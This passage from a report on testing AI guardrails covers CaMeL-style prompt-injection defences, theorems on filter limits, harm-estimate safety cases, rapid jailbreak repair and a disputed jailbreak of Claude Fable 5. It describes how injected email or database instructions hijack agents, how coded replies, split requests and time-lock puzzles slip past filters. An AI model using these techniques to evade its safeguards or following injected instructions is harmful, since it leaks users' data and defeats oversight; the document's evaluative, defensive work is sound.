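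The theorem doesn't cover the bookshop customer's question because she changed the original question instead of adding to it. The procedure can't recover the original by erasing words from a question about renamed characters. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that alter the request to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover a story that wraps the request in more than $d$ tokens. Many handwritten jailbreaks reword a request or wrap it in a long story, so the proof covers only a small part of what a public chatbot faces.

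### How CaMeL limits a deceived agent

The harm in a prompt injection usually comes from an action, such as sending an email, and a system can restrict actions without recognising the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers and others, describes a leading example called CaMeL. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent between two language models, only one of which reads untrusted material.

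Suppose a bookshop employee asks an AI agent to summarise the week's customer emails and send the summary to Maria, the manager. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's customer list to a stranger. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the three parts of CaMeL, which would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised, and sends the summary to Maria.
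2. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns a summary. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

The hidden instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that sends the customer list, and the planning model chose the recipient before any model read the emails. Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned steps the interpreter runs. If the program instead sends complaints to Maria and everything else to a colleague, an email can influence which of them receives it, but it can't add a step.

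Fixing the agent's steps in advance isn't always enough. If the employee asks the agent to send each customer's order history to the address in that customer's email, an attacker can supply a false address without changing the program. The policy has to prevent this, for instance by forbidding the agent to send private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it. The interpreter can enforce that rule because it keeps a record that the order history is private and that the address came from an email.

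### Benchmark results and lost usefulness

Nasr and colleagues left designs like CaMeL out of their study of twelve defences, but CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads. It was much more secure than prompting defences such as Spotlighting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the only two injections that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

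*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, provides an outside check. Its adaptive attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with every model tested. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time and the benchmark's fixed attacks 50.4%, so the adaptive ones may not have been a very hard test.

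The security policies make CaMeL much less useful. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the users' tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill that arrives as a file, require the agent to act on untrusted data.

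Most attacks still failed with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for the user's task was not expected to call. Two attacks of this kind succeeded anyway. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model then wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, so the untrusted file's contents again controlled what the agent did.

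Planning without seeing the data can also make agents fail more tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on a benchmark in which several agents work together on professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it knows what they look like, and stronger models seem to do this better. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model has to plan in advance for whatever the screen might show.

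### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. That includes the bookshop customer's question when she asks for an ending. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's work is accurate. A malicious email can't redirect the summary to a stranger, but it might make Maria's summary wrongly state that no customers complained.

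The protection depends on both the policies and the tracking being sound. *SPA* (2026) points out that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee requires every policy to be correct and complete. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks private information. The interpreter can miss what a program reveals by *not* taking a step, and it runs inside a loop that retries failed programs without tracking what the failures reveal. An attacker who could trigger enough retries might learn a whole secret piece by piece. CaMeL has no proof that would have ruled out such gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that the restricted form of Python used for CaMeL's programs inherits language features that make strong guarantees difficult.

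A larger gap appears when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including a co-author of the CaMeL paper, built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first agent asked the second for job applicants' details from a database, then asked the third to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first agent treated the database text as untrusted, but it included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

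They prove that this weakness is general. If at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, a system of two or more such agents doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee, even if each agent has it separately. They solve this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool.

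They also tested the systems on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the separate channels. The proof shows that the original guarantee no longer held when each agent ran CaMeL separately, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.2% alone. The zero is also weak evidence by itself, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defence. The case for the separate channels rests mainly on the argument that untrusted data can't reach an agent's instructions.

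Other work in 2026 tries to strengthen the design's guarantees. *CaMeLoT* (2026) aims to verify an agent's plan against the policies before it runs. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used a computer to check the proof that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly allows it. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many of the users' tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

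Both failures came from the same task, in which the agent had to make whatever payment a file specified. The program had marked the file as trusted, and the attacker had replaced its contents. When the researchers removed the option to trust a file, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the task. Tracking sources cannot solve this problem, because the user did ask the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

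### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems limit what any filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads only a model's replies and judges them by their meaning. Suppose the bookshop's customer asks the assistant to answer "hardback" if the heroine dies and "paperback" if she marries. The reply "hardback" gives away the ending, but a filter that doesn't know the code can't detect this.

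Their theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter must treat a coded reply as it would the plain one if the user can decode it. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all possible replies up to some length $n$, and $P$ the set that the filter allows. For any allowed reply, some code turns a forbidden reply into it, and the user might know that code. The filter would therefore have to forbid the allowed reply too, which is a contradiction unless

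$$P\in\{\varnothing,\ \Sigma^n\}$$

A filter that must never make a mistake and has no information about the user's question has to block everything or allow everything. A filter that also reads the question can detect the customer setting up her code, and one that is allowed some mistakes can treat a reply about opening hours as probably not coded. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to filters that read both sides of a conversation. They add that if the code comes as a complicated program, a filter may be unable to determine what the program does without running it.

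An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless parts. In one conversation, the customer asks which characters appear in the last chapter, and in another she asks which appear in the first. Each list is harmless by itself, but comparing them shows who has disappeared. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss this. The customer has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, so the attack is harder for someone who needs the model's help because they lack that knowledge.

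Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that run much faster than the model they protect, as most must to be affordable. They use a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. One version requires the reader to calculate

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

by squaring the number $r$ over and over, $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The sender can take a shortcut because she made $n$ by multiplying two large prime numbers and knows what they are.

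An attacker can hide a request in the word choice of an innocent-looking prompt, encoded as a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, some models have no fast filter that can tell these prompts from innocent ones. For the proof, they construct a model that looks for hidden requests and obeys them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail on any model now in use.

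They point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. An ordinary model has no obvious reason to learn to open sealed requests, but a supplier could build one that does. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a company that puts a lightweight filter around a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

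A similar theorem covers filters on the model's answers, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when nobody can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, as with a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

These results don't rule out several defences, including classifiers that read a model's internal activity, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such a classifier. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can use a system and monitoring what users do. A filter that someone can eventually beat may still make attacks harder. The theorems concern perfect filters, not how long it takes to beat an imperfect one, so they don't contradict AISI's finding that an expert took much longer to jailbreak one leading system than an earlier one.

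The theorems about filters also don't apply to CaMeL's restrictions on actions, because those restrictions work without recognising harmful text. But the harm from a jailbreak is often in the text itself, so there is no action to block. The closest equivalent is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, as the bookshop did with the last chapters.

### Checking a guarantee

With a guarantee, the tester's main job is to check assumptions instead of guessing attacks. Each assumption should lead to a test on the system that customers actually use:

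| Guarantee | What it assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| No customer can extract the new novel's ending | The last chapters never reach the assistant | Search its files, web access and logs for text from those chapters |
| Erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter does of plain ones | The attacker only adds tokens, up to the limit, and the system checks every shortened version | Measure the filter on plain harmful requests, and confirm the limit and the number of checks |
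| A hidden instruction can't add a step to an agent's plan | The planning model never reads untrusted text | Plant a harmless marker phrase in every untrusted source, and search for it in everything the planning model reads |
| The agent can't send private data to outsiders | The policies are correct and cover every tool | Call each tool directly with forbidden data, without using a language model |

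The marker phrase would have exposed the fault in the three-agent system without an attack, because the phrase would have appeared in the third agent's instructions. But if the phrase never appears, that shows only that it stayed out during the tested tasks. The tester should also read the code and trace every route text can take to the planning model, including messages from other agents.

The running system may also differ from the one in the proof. Kumar and colleagues offer a faster version of erase-and-check that checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of GCG's attacks, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because it may skip the one shortened prompt that removes exactly the attack text. Similarly, a company that turns off CaMeL's policies so the system can complete more tasks can't cite security results from tests with the policies on.

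Exceptions need the same scrutiny. If the bookshop's agent has to pay suppliers' invoices, it must be allowed to act on an invoice's contents. In the language that Garby and colleagues built, every exception is an explicit instruction in the program, so a reviewer can list them all. The shop can then decide how to protect each one, for example by having Maria approve any payment to a new account.

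## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and for how long

If the bookshop's repaired filter has withstood all twenty testers, the shop should probably put the assistant online. If the filter fails, a customer learns how a novel ends, which she could have found in an online plot summary. The same test result would not justify releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful attack might kill thousands of people and the attacker might have no other source of help.

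*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, separates what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. Attacking a guardrail can show how hard it is to beat, but a decision about release also requires knowing how much harm would follow if someone beat it, which the attack can't show.

Whether the evidence is enough also depends on the attacker's alternatives. An attacker refused by one model will probably try others, as FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. If a rival model gives the same dangerous help and is easy to break, a second weak guardrail adds less harm than it otherwise would. A developer can't rely on this for long, because the rival may improve its guardrail, or the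 developer's next model may have capabilities the rival's lacks.

A developer can also usually release a model to some users without releasing it to everyone. Evidence too weak for a public launch may be enough for a release to fifty laboratories whose staff the developer has vetted, since few of those staff will attack the guardrail and the developer can trace anyone who does.

### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of harm

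A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because its guardrails keep people from using the ones it has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety cases of both kinds. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts with a model that is dangerous without its guardrails, so the argument depends on them. AISI, the UK institute that helped write the example, presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one way to connect test results to decisions, though not the only one.

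The hypothetical developer claims that its assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or money per year. To support this claim, it has each member of a red team try to get the assistant to answer a list of harmful requests. The developer plots how many answers each person got against the time they spent getting past the guardrails. It adds time for account bans, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

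The next step is to estimate what this delay does to real attackers. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

$$\text{risk}=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Experts estimate most of these quantities. The red team's results come in through $p$, because guardrails make each stage of an attempt take longer:

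$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests answered so far, $Q$ is the number of answers an attacker can use per day, and $E(r)$ is the time spent getting past the guardrails for those requests. An attacker who needs 60 answers and can use three a day needs 20 days without guardrails. If the red team's curve gives 40 days of evasion for 60 answers, the same attacker needs 60 days for the same chance of success.

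Some attackers will give up before then. The table uses invented figures: ten attempts a year, a 5% chance of success for anyone who gets all 60 answers, and $100 million of damage per success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 0.02 | – |
| Assistant without guardrails | 20 | 50% | 0.25 | $23 million |
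| Guardrails that take 10 days to evade | 30 | 35% | 0.175 | $15.5 million |
| Guardrails that take 40 days to evade | 60 | 10% | 0.05 | $3 million |

With a threshold of $5 million a year, the developer could release the assistant with the stronger guardrails but not with the weaker ones. The last column subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Anyone who reuses the paper's formula for that baseline should check it first, because the printed version uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which would make the harm added by a guarded assistant zero or negative.

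The threshold still applies after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, searches social media, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. If the forecast harm is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the guardrails or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the guardrails useless. The yearly risk climbs gradually because attackers still need time to finish their work. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

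### The assumptions that matter most

The case depends on harm taking time. It assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, and that a novice can use only a fixed number of answers a day, so extra answers don't help. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm, neither the delay nor the month for repairs would help much. Clymer and colleagues say their case is hard to make for such threats and leave the fastest ones as an open problem.

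Expert guesses can affect the decision more than anything the red team finds. In the worked example, if the estimated damage from a successful attack were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the stronger guardrails would allow $30 million of added harm a year and fail the test, even though nobody had found a new jailbreak. The paper describes the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The calculation is more useful for showing which inputs could change the decision than for producing a figure to publish.

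The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that their number is fixed. A public jailbreak could break both assumptions, since it saves other attackers the time of finding their own and the publicity may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Letting the red team use public jailbreaks accounts for the time saved but not for the extra attackers, whom the simulation leaves out. The real delay before reaching the threshold could therefore be shorter than three months.

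The conclusion also depends on experts being right that the model can add serious risk only by the route they studied, and on the list of requests representing that route. A developer could measure perfectly how much effort evasion takes on one route while attackers use another.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their modelling assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err towards overstating the risk. An outsider can check whether the chosen values do so for the quantities that the red team measures, but not for the number of people who want to cause mass harm, because there are too few cases to check against.

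### GovAI's recommendations and FAR.AI's floor

In its June 2026 report on biological misuse, GovAI asks what developers should publish so that others can judge their guardrails. Its seven recommendations fall under four principles:

- **Comparability (1 and 2).** Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, including false positives, and report robustness in a standard way. That covers how easily someone can bypass the guardrails and how well the model performs afterwards.
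- **Deployment (3).** They should judge each major way of offering a model separately.
- **Change over time (4 and 5).** They should say how their requirements tighten as a model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier, and how new findings lead them to reassess the guardrails.
- **Legitimate science (6 and 7).** They should create trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, and add other oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

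The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in how developers often assign guardrails. They sort models into a few broad tiers of danger and attach a set of guardrails to each, but a model near the top of a tier can be much more helpful to an attacker than one near the bottom. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results into a judgement of whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. It describes the framework as preliminary, so developers can't yet use it to decide whether a deployment passes.

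FAR.AI offers something like a pass mark, the Minimal Standard defined by Timm and colleagues. To meet it, a system must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to known or easily found versions of common jailbreaks. They set it at a level that developers can reach with publicly described defences that several already use in their products.

A failure is informative because it shows that an attack that takes few resources works and that competitors know how to stop it. It's also unlikely to be a grading error, since FAR.AI's graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success. A pass is much weaker evidence, as FAR.AI itself says. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can work where fixed attacks have stopped making progress.

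The standard therefore works best as a first filter. A buyer who needs protection against these harms can reject a model that fails, or require another layer of defence, without paying for further tests. If the model passes, the buyer still has to commission adaptive testing. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, which would be reasonable if it isn't the only condition.

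| | Example safety case | GovAI | Minimal Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Is the expected harm below a threshold? | What must a developer report? | Do common attacks fail? |
| A universal jailbreak | Tolerable if the developer responds in time | Report how easy it is and what the model can then do | A failure, if a common attack achieves it |
| Harmless requests blocked | Not part of the claim | Report the rate | Not part of the definition |
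| After release | Continuous testing, one month to respond | Report how findings change the assessment | Tests of major new models, periodic revision |

The sharpest disagreement is over universal jailbreaks. Suppose testers use public techniques to find one in a model's biology guardrails, and the developer fixes it in ten days. Timm and colleagues hold that any universal jailbreak in a domain like biology calls for better guardrails. Under the safety case, the developer could still be within its threshold, because a novice needs longer than ten days to do harm.

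Both positions are defensible because they answer different questions. The jailbreak shows that the developer neglected known defences, but not that the expected harm was high. Still, when the possible harm is very large and the estimate of it very uncertain, a developer has little excuse for skipping a proven defence that takes few resources, even if it expects little harm.

They also treat the attacker's alternatives differently. The safety case counts only harm that the assistant adds. The paper doesn't settle whether the baseline without the assistant includes rival assistants, and if it does, each developer could point to the others' weak guardrails to justify its own. The Minimal Standard rules out this excuse because it applies to every model regardless of the others' failures. But it bases the required level of protection on current practice, so a model could pass by matching the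 best developers' defences even if those were all too weak for the danger.

### How much of the time a jailbreak works

All three approaches allow for the guardrail to be beaten after the test. If a new jailbreak appears on average $g$ days after the last fix, and the developer takes $d$ days to detect and fix it, the share of time during which a jailbreak works is

$$\text{exposure}=\frac{d}{g+d}$$

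If a new jailbreak appears 60 days after each fix and fixing it takes five days, a jailbreak works for five days out of every 65.

| Days from a fix to the next jailbreak | Days to detect and fix it | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 7.7% |
| 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 25 | 29% |
| 1 | 5 | 83% |

The interval $g$ depends on who is looking for jailbreaks, so the developer must calculate it for a stated attacker. An expert team that needed only hours to find each new jailbreak, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, could achieve something closer to the last row. A novice who waits for jailbreaks to appear on a forum might face something closer to the first row.

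An exposure of 7.7% amounts to 28 days a year, split into five or six periods of about five days each. Whether that matters depends on how long an attacker needs help to cause harm. Five days is too short for someone who needs two months of continuous help. But someone who wants a single working piece of malicious code needs only an hour and can wait for the next period, so for them the number of periods per year matters more than their total length.

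An attacker can also keep using saved answers after the flaw that produced them is fixed. They might ask for everything in one afternoon and use the replies over the following months. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a novice gains nothing from extra answers on the same day. That assumption would be risky for any project whose steps the attacker can list in advance. The bookshop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because one customer with a working trick could collect all 50 endings before closing time and post them online.

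The formula fails completely when nobody detects a jailbreak. If a developer finds and fixes five jailbreaks in a year, taking five days for each, its records show 25 days of exposure, or about 7% of the year. But if a criminal group used a sixth jailbreak all year without anyone noticing, the true figure was 100%. The obstacles to reporting that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe make such gaps more likely, and people who intend to misuse a jailbreak have the most reason to keep it secret.

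Even for jailbreaks the developer finds, exposure should be counted from when the jailbreak first works, not from when someone reports it. If people used one for 20 days before the report and the fix took five more, exposure is 29%, not 7.7%. The developer can partly correct its records by running each new detector over old traffic to find the earliest use. Several jailbreaks may also work at once. With three independent sources of jailbreaks, each giving an exposure of 7.7%, at least one working jailbreak exists 21% of the time.

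### Rapid response

Developers can reduce exposure by fixing jailbreaks faster. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a guardrail that nobody can beat. They started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They then used a language model to write about 1,000 similar prompts for each kind and retrained an input filter on them.

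The success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of variants that the filter had not seen, such as the same attack in a different code, fell more than 15-fold. The filter blocked few additional harmless questions. The generated prompts accounted for much of the improvement. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained on the full training set.

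Peng and colleagues wrote the variants themselves, and nobody who knew how the retrained filter worked tried to attack it. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer soon after the model gave it, so it measured how quickly the filter learned but not how quickly the developer could detect harmful answers. They conclude that rapid response suits threats where each failure does little harm or where the attacker needs sustained access, but it may not be enough where one answer can do great damage.

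Later work has made the repair faster and more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance on each new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) writes rules instead of retraining. After one batch of 20 attacks, it cut the attack success rate to almost zero for all four kinds of attack tested, but each later batch used the same kind of attack as the first.

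*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports figures from a commercial product at the security company Sangfor, where dealing with a new threat used to take a few days to a couple of weeks. An automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, and in two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over. Sangfor staff helped write the paper, and no outsider has confirmed the figures.

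The process starts only after a person has confirmed the failure and gathered at least 30 examples. For new kinds of jailbreak, staff still have to find the attacks in customer reports, internal tests, research papers and forums. Waiting for 30 real examples is acceptable for gambling advice, one of the harms in the study, but not for biological weapons, where a developer could instead write its own examples from a single report.

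*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates part of the search by looking for new datasets and papers on jailbreaks every week or month. If an attack is published at a random time, the next weekly search is about 3.5 days away on average, and the next monthly search about 15 days. The system also favours popular datasets, so it may not pick up an attack until the attack is well known, and it can't find one that its inventor keeps private.

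Faster repair therefore shortens only part of the delay. If a jailbreak appears 60 days after the last fix and goes unnoticed for 14 days, cutting the repair time from five days to one reduces exposure from 24% to 20%. Noticing the jailbreak on the first day and still taking five days to repair it reduces exposure to 9%. Most published results concern repair rather than detection.

A developer that relies on rapid response should test it like any other guardrail. Successful jailbreaks may be too rare in a test to show how well the repairs work, so Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of each successful jailbreak and giving them to different testers. The developer can then measure how often a repair stops testers who start from a slightly different version of the jailbreak.

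### When a result expires

A robustness claim should expire on a stated date, or earlier if someone confirms a break that refutes it or if the system, the known attacks or the stakes change materially. After any of these events, the developer has to retest before repeating the claim:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a change to its settings | Repeat the full test, including false positives |
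| A new tool, data source or platform | Test the new routes for prompt injection, and repeat the jailbreak test on the new configuration |
| A new or retrained classifier | Rerun the old attacks and harmless requests, then attack the new classifier directly |
| A new public technique | Fit the technique to this guardrail, and don't just replay the published prompts |
| A stronger attacker, such as a better automated one | Repeat the adaptive test with that attacker and the same budget |
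| A more dangerous capability, or a wider group of users | Reconsider whether the old evidence is enough, even if the guardrail hasn't changed |

Model updates need a full test because they can make a guardrail better in one area and worse in another. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer who retested only biology would have reported an improvement.

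Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. FAR.AI mostly tested models at or near their highest reasoning level, so a company that turns reasoning down to save money can't assume the results apply to its product. FAR.AI also tested the models as chatbots without tools, and an agent that can read files or run code gives attackers more ways to attack.

Choosing the expiry date takes judgement, but past breaks give a rough guide. If new jailbreaks arrive at random and average one every 60 days, a claim that nobody can get through has a 61% chance of remaining true for 30 days, 37% for 60 days and 5% for 180 days. With that history, a developer shouldn't give the claim a six-month expiry date. For the most serious harms, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously, for example through a permanent bounty. The date then shows how recent the latest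 results are.

The bookshop might publish this after testing its repaired filter:

> From 1 to 28 March, twenty paid testers attacked version 4.3 of our assistant. They knew how the filter works, and each had 20 hours and 500 questions. Nobody got the endings of more than 5 of the 50 novels on our list. At the same settings, the assistant blocked 0.6% of ordinary harmless questions and 4% of harmless questions about plots. This result expires on 31 May, or earlier if we change the model, the filter, the assistant's tools or the account rules, or if we learn of a working method that our testers did not try. We will announce an early expiry on this page within two working days.

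A reader can tell from this whether the claim still applies. The promise to announce an early expiry matters because customers can't see most of these changes. That promise depends on the shop having a way for outsiders to report breaks.

### A scale for the strength of evidence

A buyer comparing several products may want a shorter description of the evidence. The scale below is new to this report and combines the methods covered so far. No standards body has published or tested it.

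| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guardrail blocked a fixed list of attacks that the developer already had | Continuing development, or release where a failure is merely annoying |
| 2 | It blocked whole kinds of attack, from separate sources, that the developer had not seen | A customer-service assistant with no private data and no power to act |
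| 3 | It withstood outsiders who combined public techniques in new ways | An assistant whose failures cause limited and reversible harm |
| 4 | It withstood adaptive attacks by the developer's own testers at a stated budget | The same kind of assistant with more users, or a limited trial of a riskier one |
| 5 | It withstood independent adaptive testing at a stated budget, by testers free to report what they found | Public release where failures could be serious, if monitoring and repair are also fast enough |

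Each grade also requires the evidence for the grades below it. Otherwise a product could claim grade 5 after passing a difficult adaptive test even though it fails against an old trick the testers never tried. At every grade, the developer must show that the false positive rate stayed within its limit on the same version and settings.

The grade means little without the number of testing hours and the date. Ten hours of independent testing could be weaker evidence than a thousand hours by the developer's staff, so a buyer should compare "grade 5, 400 hours, March" with "grade 4, 5,000 hours, January" and not simply prefer the higher grade. Proofs, and designs that restrict what an agent can do, don't fit on the scale because their strength depends on assumptions that a tester has to check separately.

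Even grade 5 is not enough by itself for a model that could give substantial help with biological weapons. The developer would also need a safety case that covers how much harm a break could do and how quickly the developer would notice one. Grade 2 is probably enough for the bookshop, which paid for more mainly to advertise the result.

The published record of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the scale would apply. Its result against FAR.AI's combinations is the kind of evidence grade 3 requires, but AISI's jailbreaks would have ruled out grade 5 for cyber misuse. OpenAI has since made fixes, but grade 5 would remain ruled out until an independent team attacks the repaired system and fails.

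When a claim expires, the developer can rerun its fixed list overnight to justify a new grade 1 claim, but it has to requalify for any higher grade.

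## Judging a reported break: the Claude Fable 5 case and severity ratings

The bookshop promised to withdraw its result early if it learned of a working method that its testers had not tried. In April a stranger emails a screenshot in which the assistant appears to give away the ending of a novel. The shop must decide whether the screenshot shows a break and, if so, how much less to trust its filter.

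Staff can start by putting the reported question to the same version of the assistant, at the same settings. They should do this many times because replies vary. If a method works on average once in 50 tries, there is about a 90% chance that five attempts will all fail. Staff should also look for the original conversation in the logs, since the reply may have come from last year's assistant or another company's chatbot, or been faked in an image editor.

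Suppose the reply is real but the novel is *Pride and Prejudice*. Anyone can read that ending in an encyclopedia, so the stranger has gained nothing. The shop should still try the method on other novels and find out why it worked. If it worked because someone misspelled the heroine's name in the filter's list, correcting the spelling fixes the problem. If it worked because the reply was in Welsh, which the filter can't read, every ending is exposed, and other languages will probably work too.

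How much confidence the shop should lose depends on what it claimed. One repeatable ending refutes the claim that nobody can get an ending out of the assistant, but it is consistent with the published result that no tester got more than five in March. The shop never said how many endings a "working method" must produce, so it and the stranger could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this is a break.

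Even a narrow break can be evidence of a wider weakness. Suppose the shop had put the chance of a general weakness at 20%, and thinks a trick like this is three times as likely to turn up if that weakness exists as if it doesn't. The odds of a general weakness then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43% chance. That is far from proof, but it justifies spending a few days attacking the same spot.

### The first claimed jailbreak of Fable 5

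A public dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 centred on the same points. Anthropic released the model on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer guardrails. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

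Claude Fable 5 was released for public use. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier triggers, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Anthropic told ITPro that, before the launch, an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations found none either, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total for all testers, including Anthropic's own, at "thousands of hours". It also says that narrower jailbreaks work on every guardrail in the industry, and that someone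 will probably find a universal one eventually.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" the model. He posted screenshots on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that he had coaxed the model past its refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers.

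Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, so the disputed outputs may have come from either model. SecurityWeek doesn't say which model wrote them, and outsiders can't check because only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also defined a jailbreak narrowly, counting only methods that get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. But refusal training is a guardrail too, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answers are harmless. If Anthropic's account is right, the screenshots should reduce confidence in the model's refusals but hardly at all in its classifiers.

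### Amazon's report and the export controls

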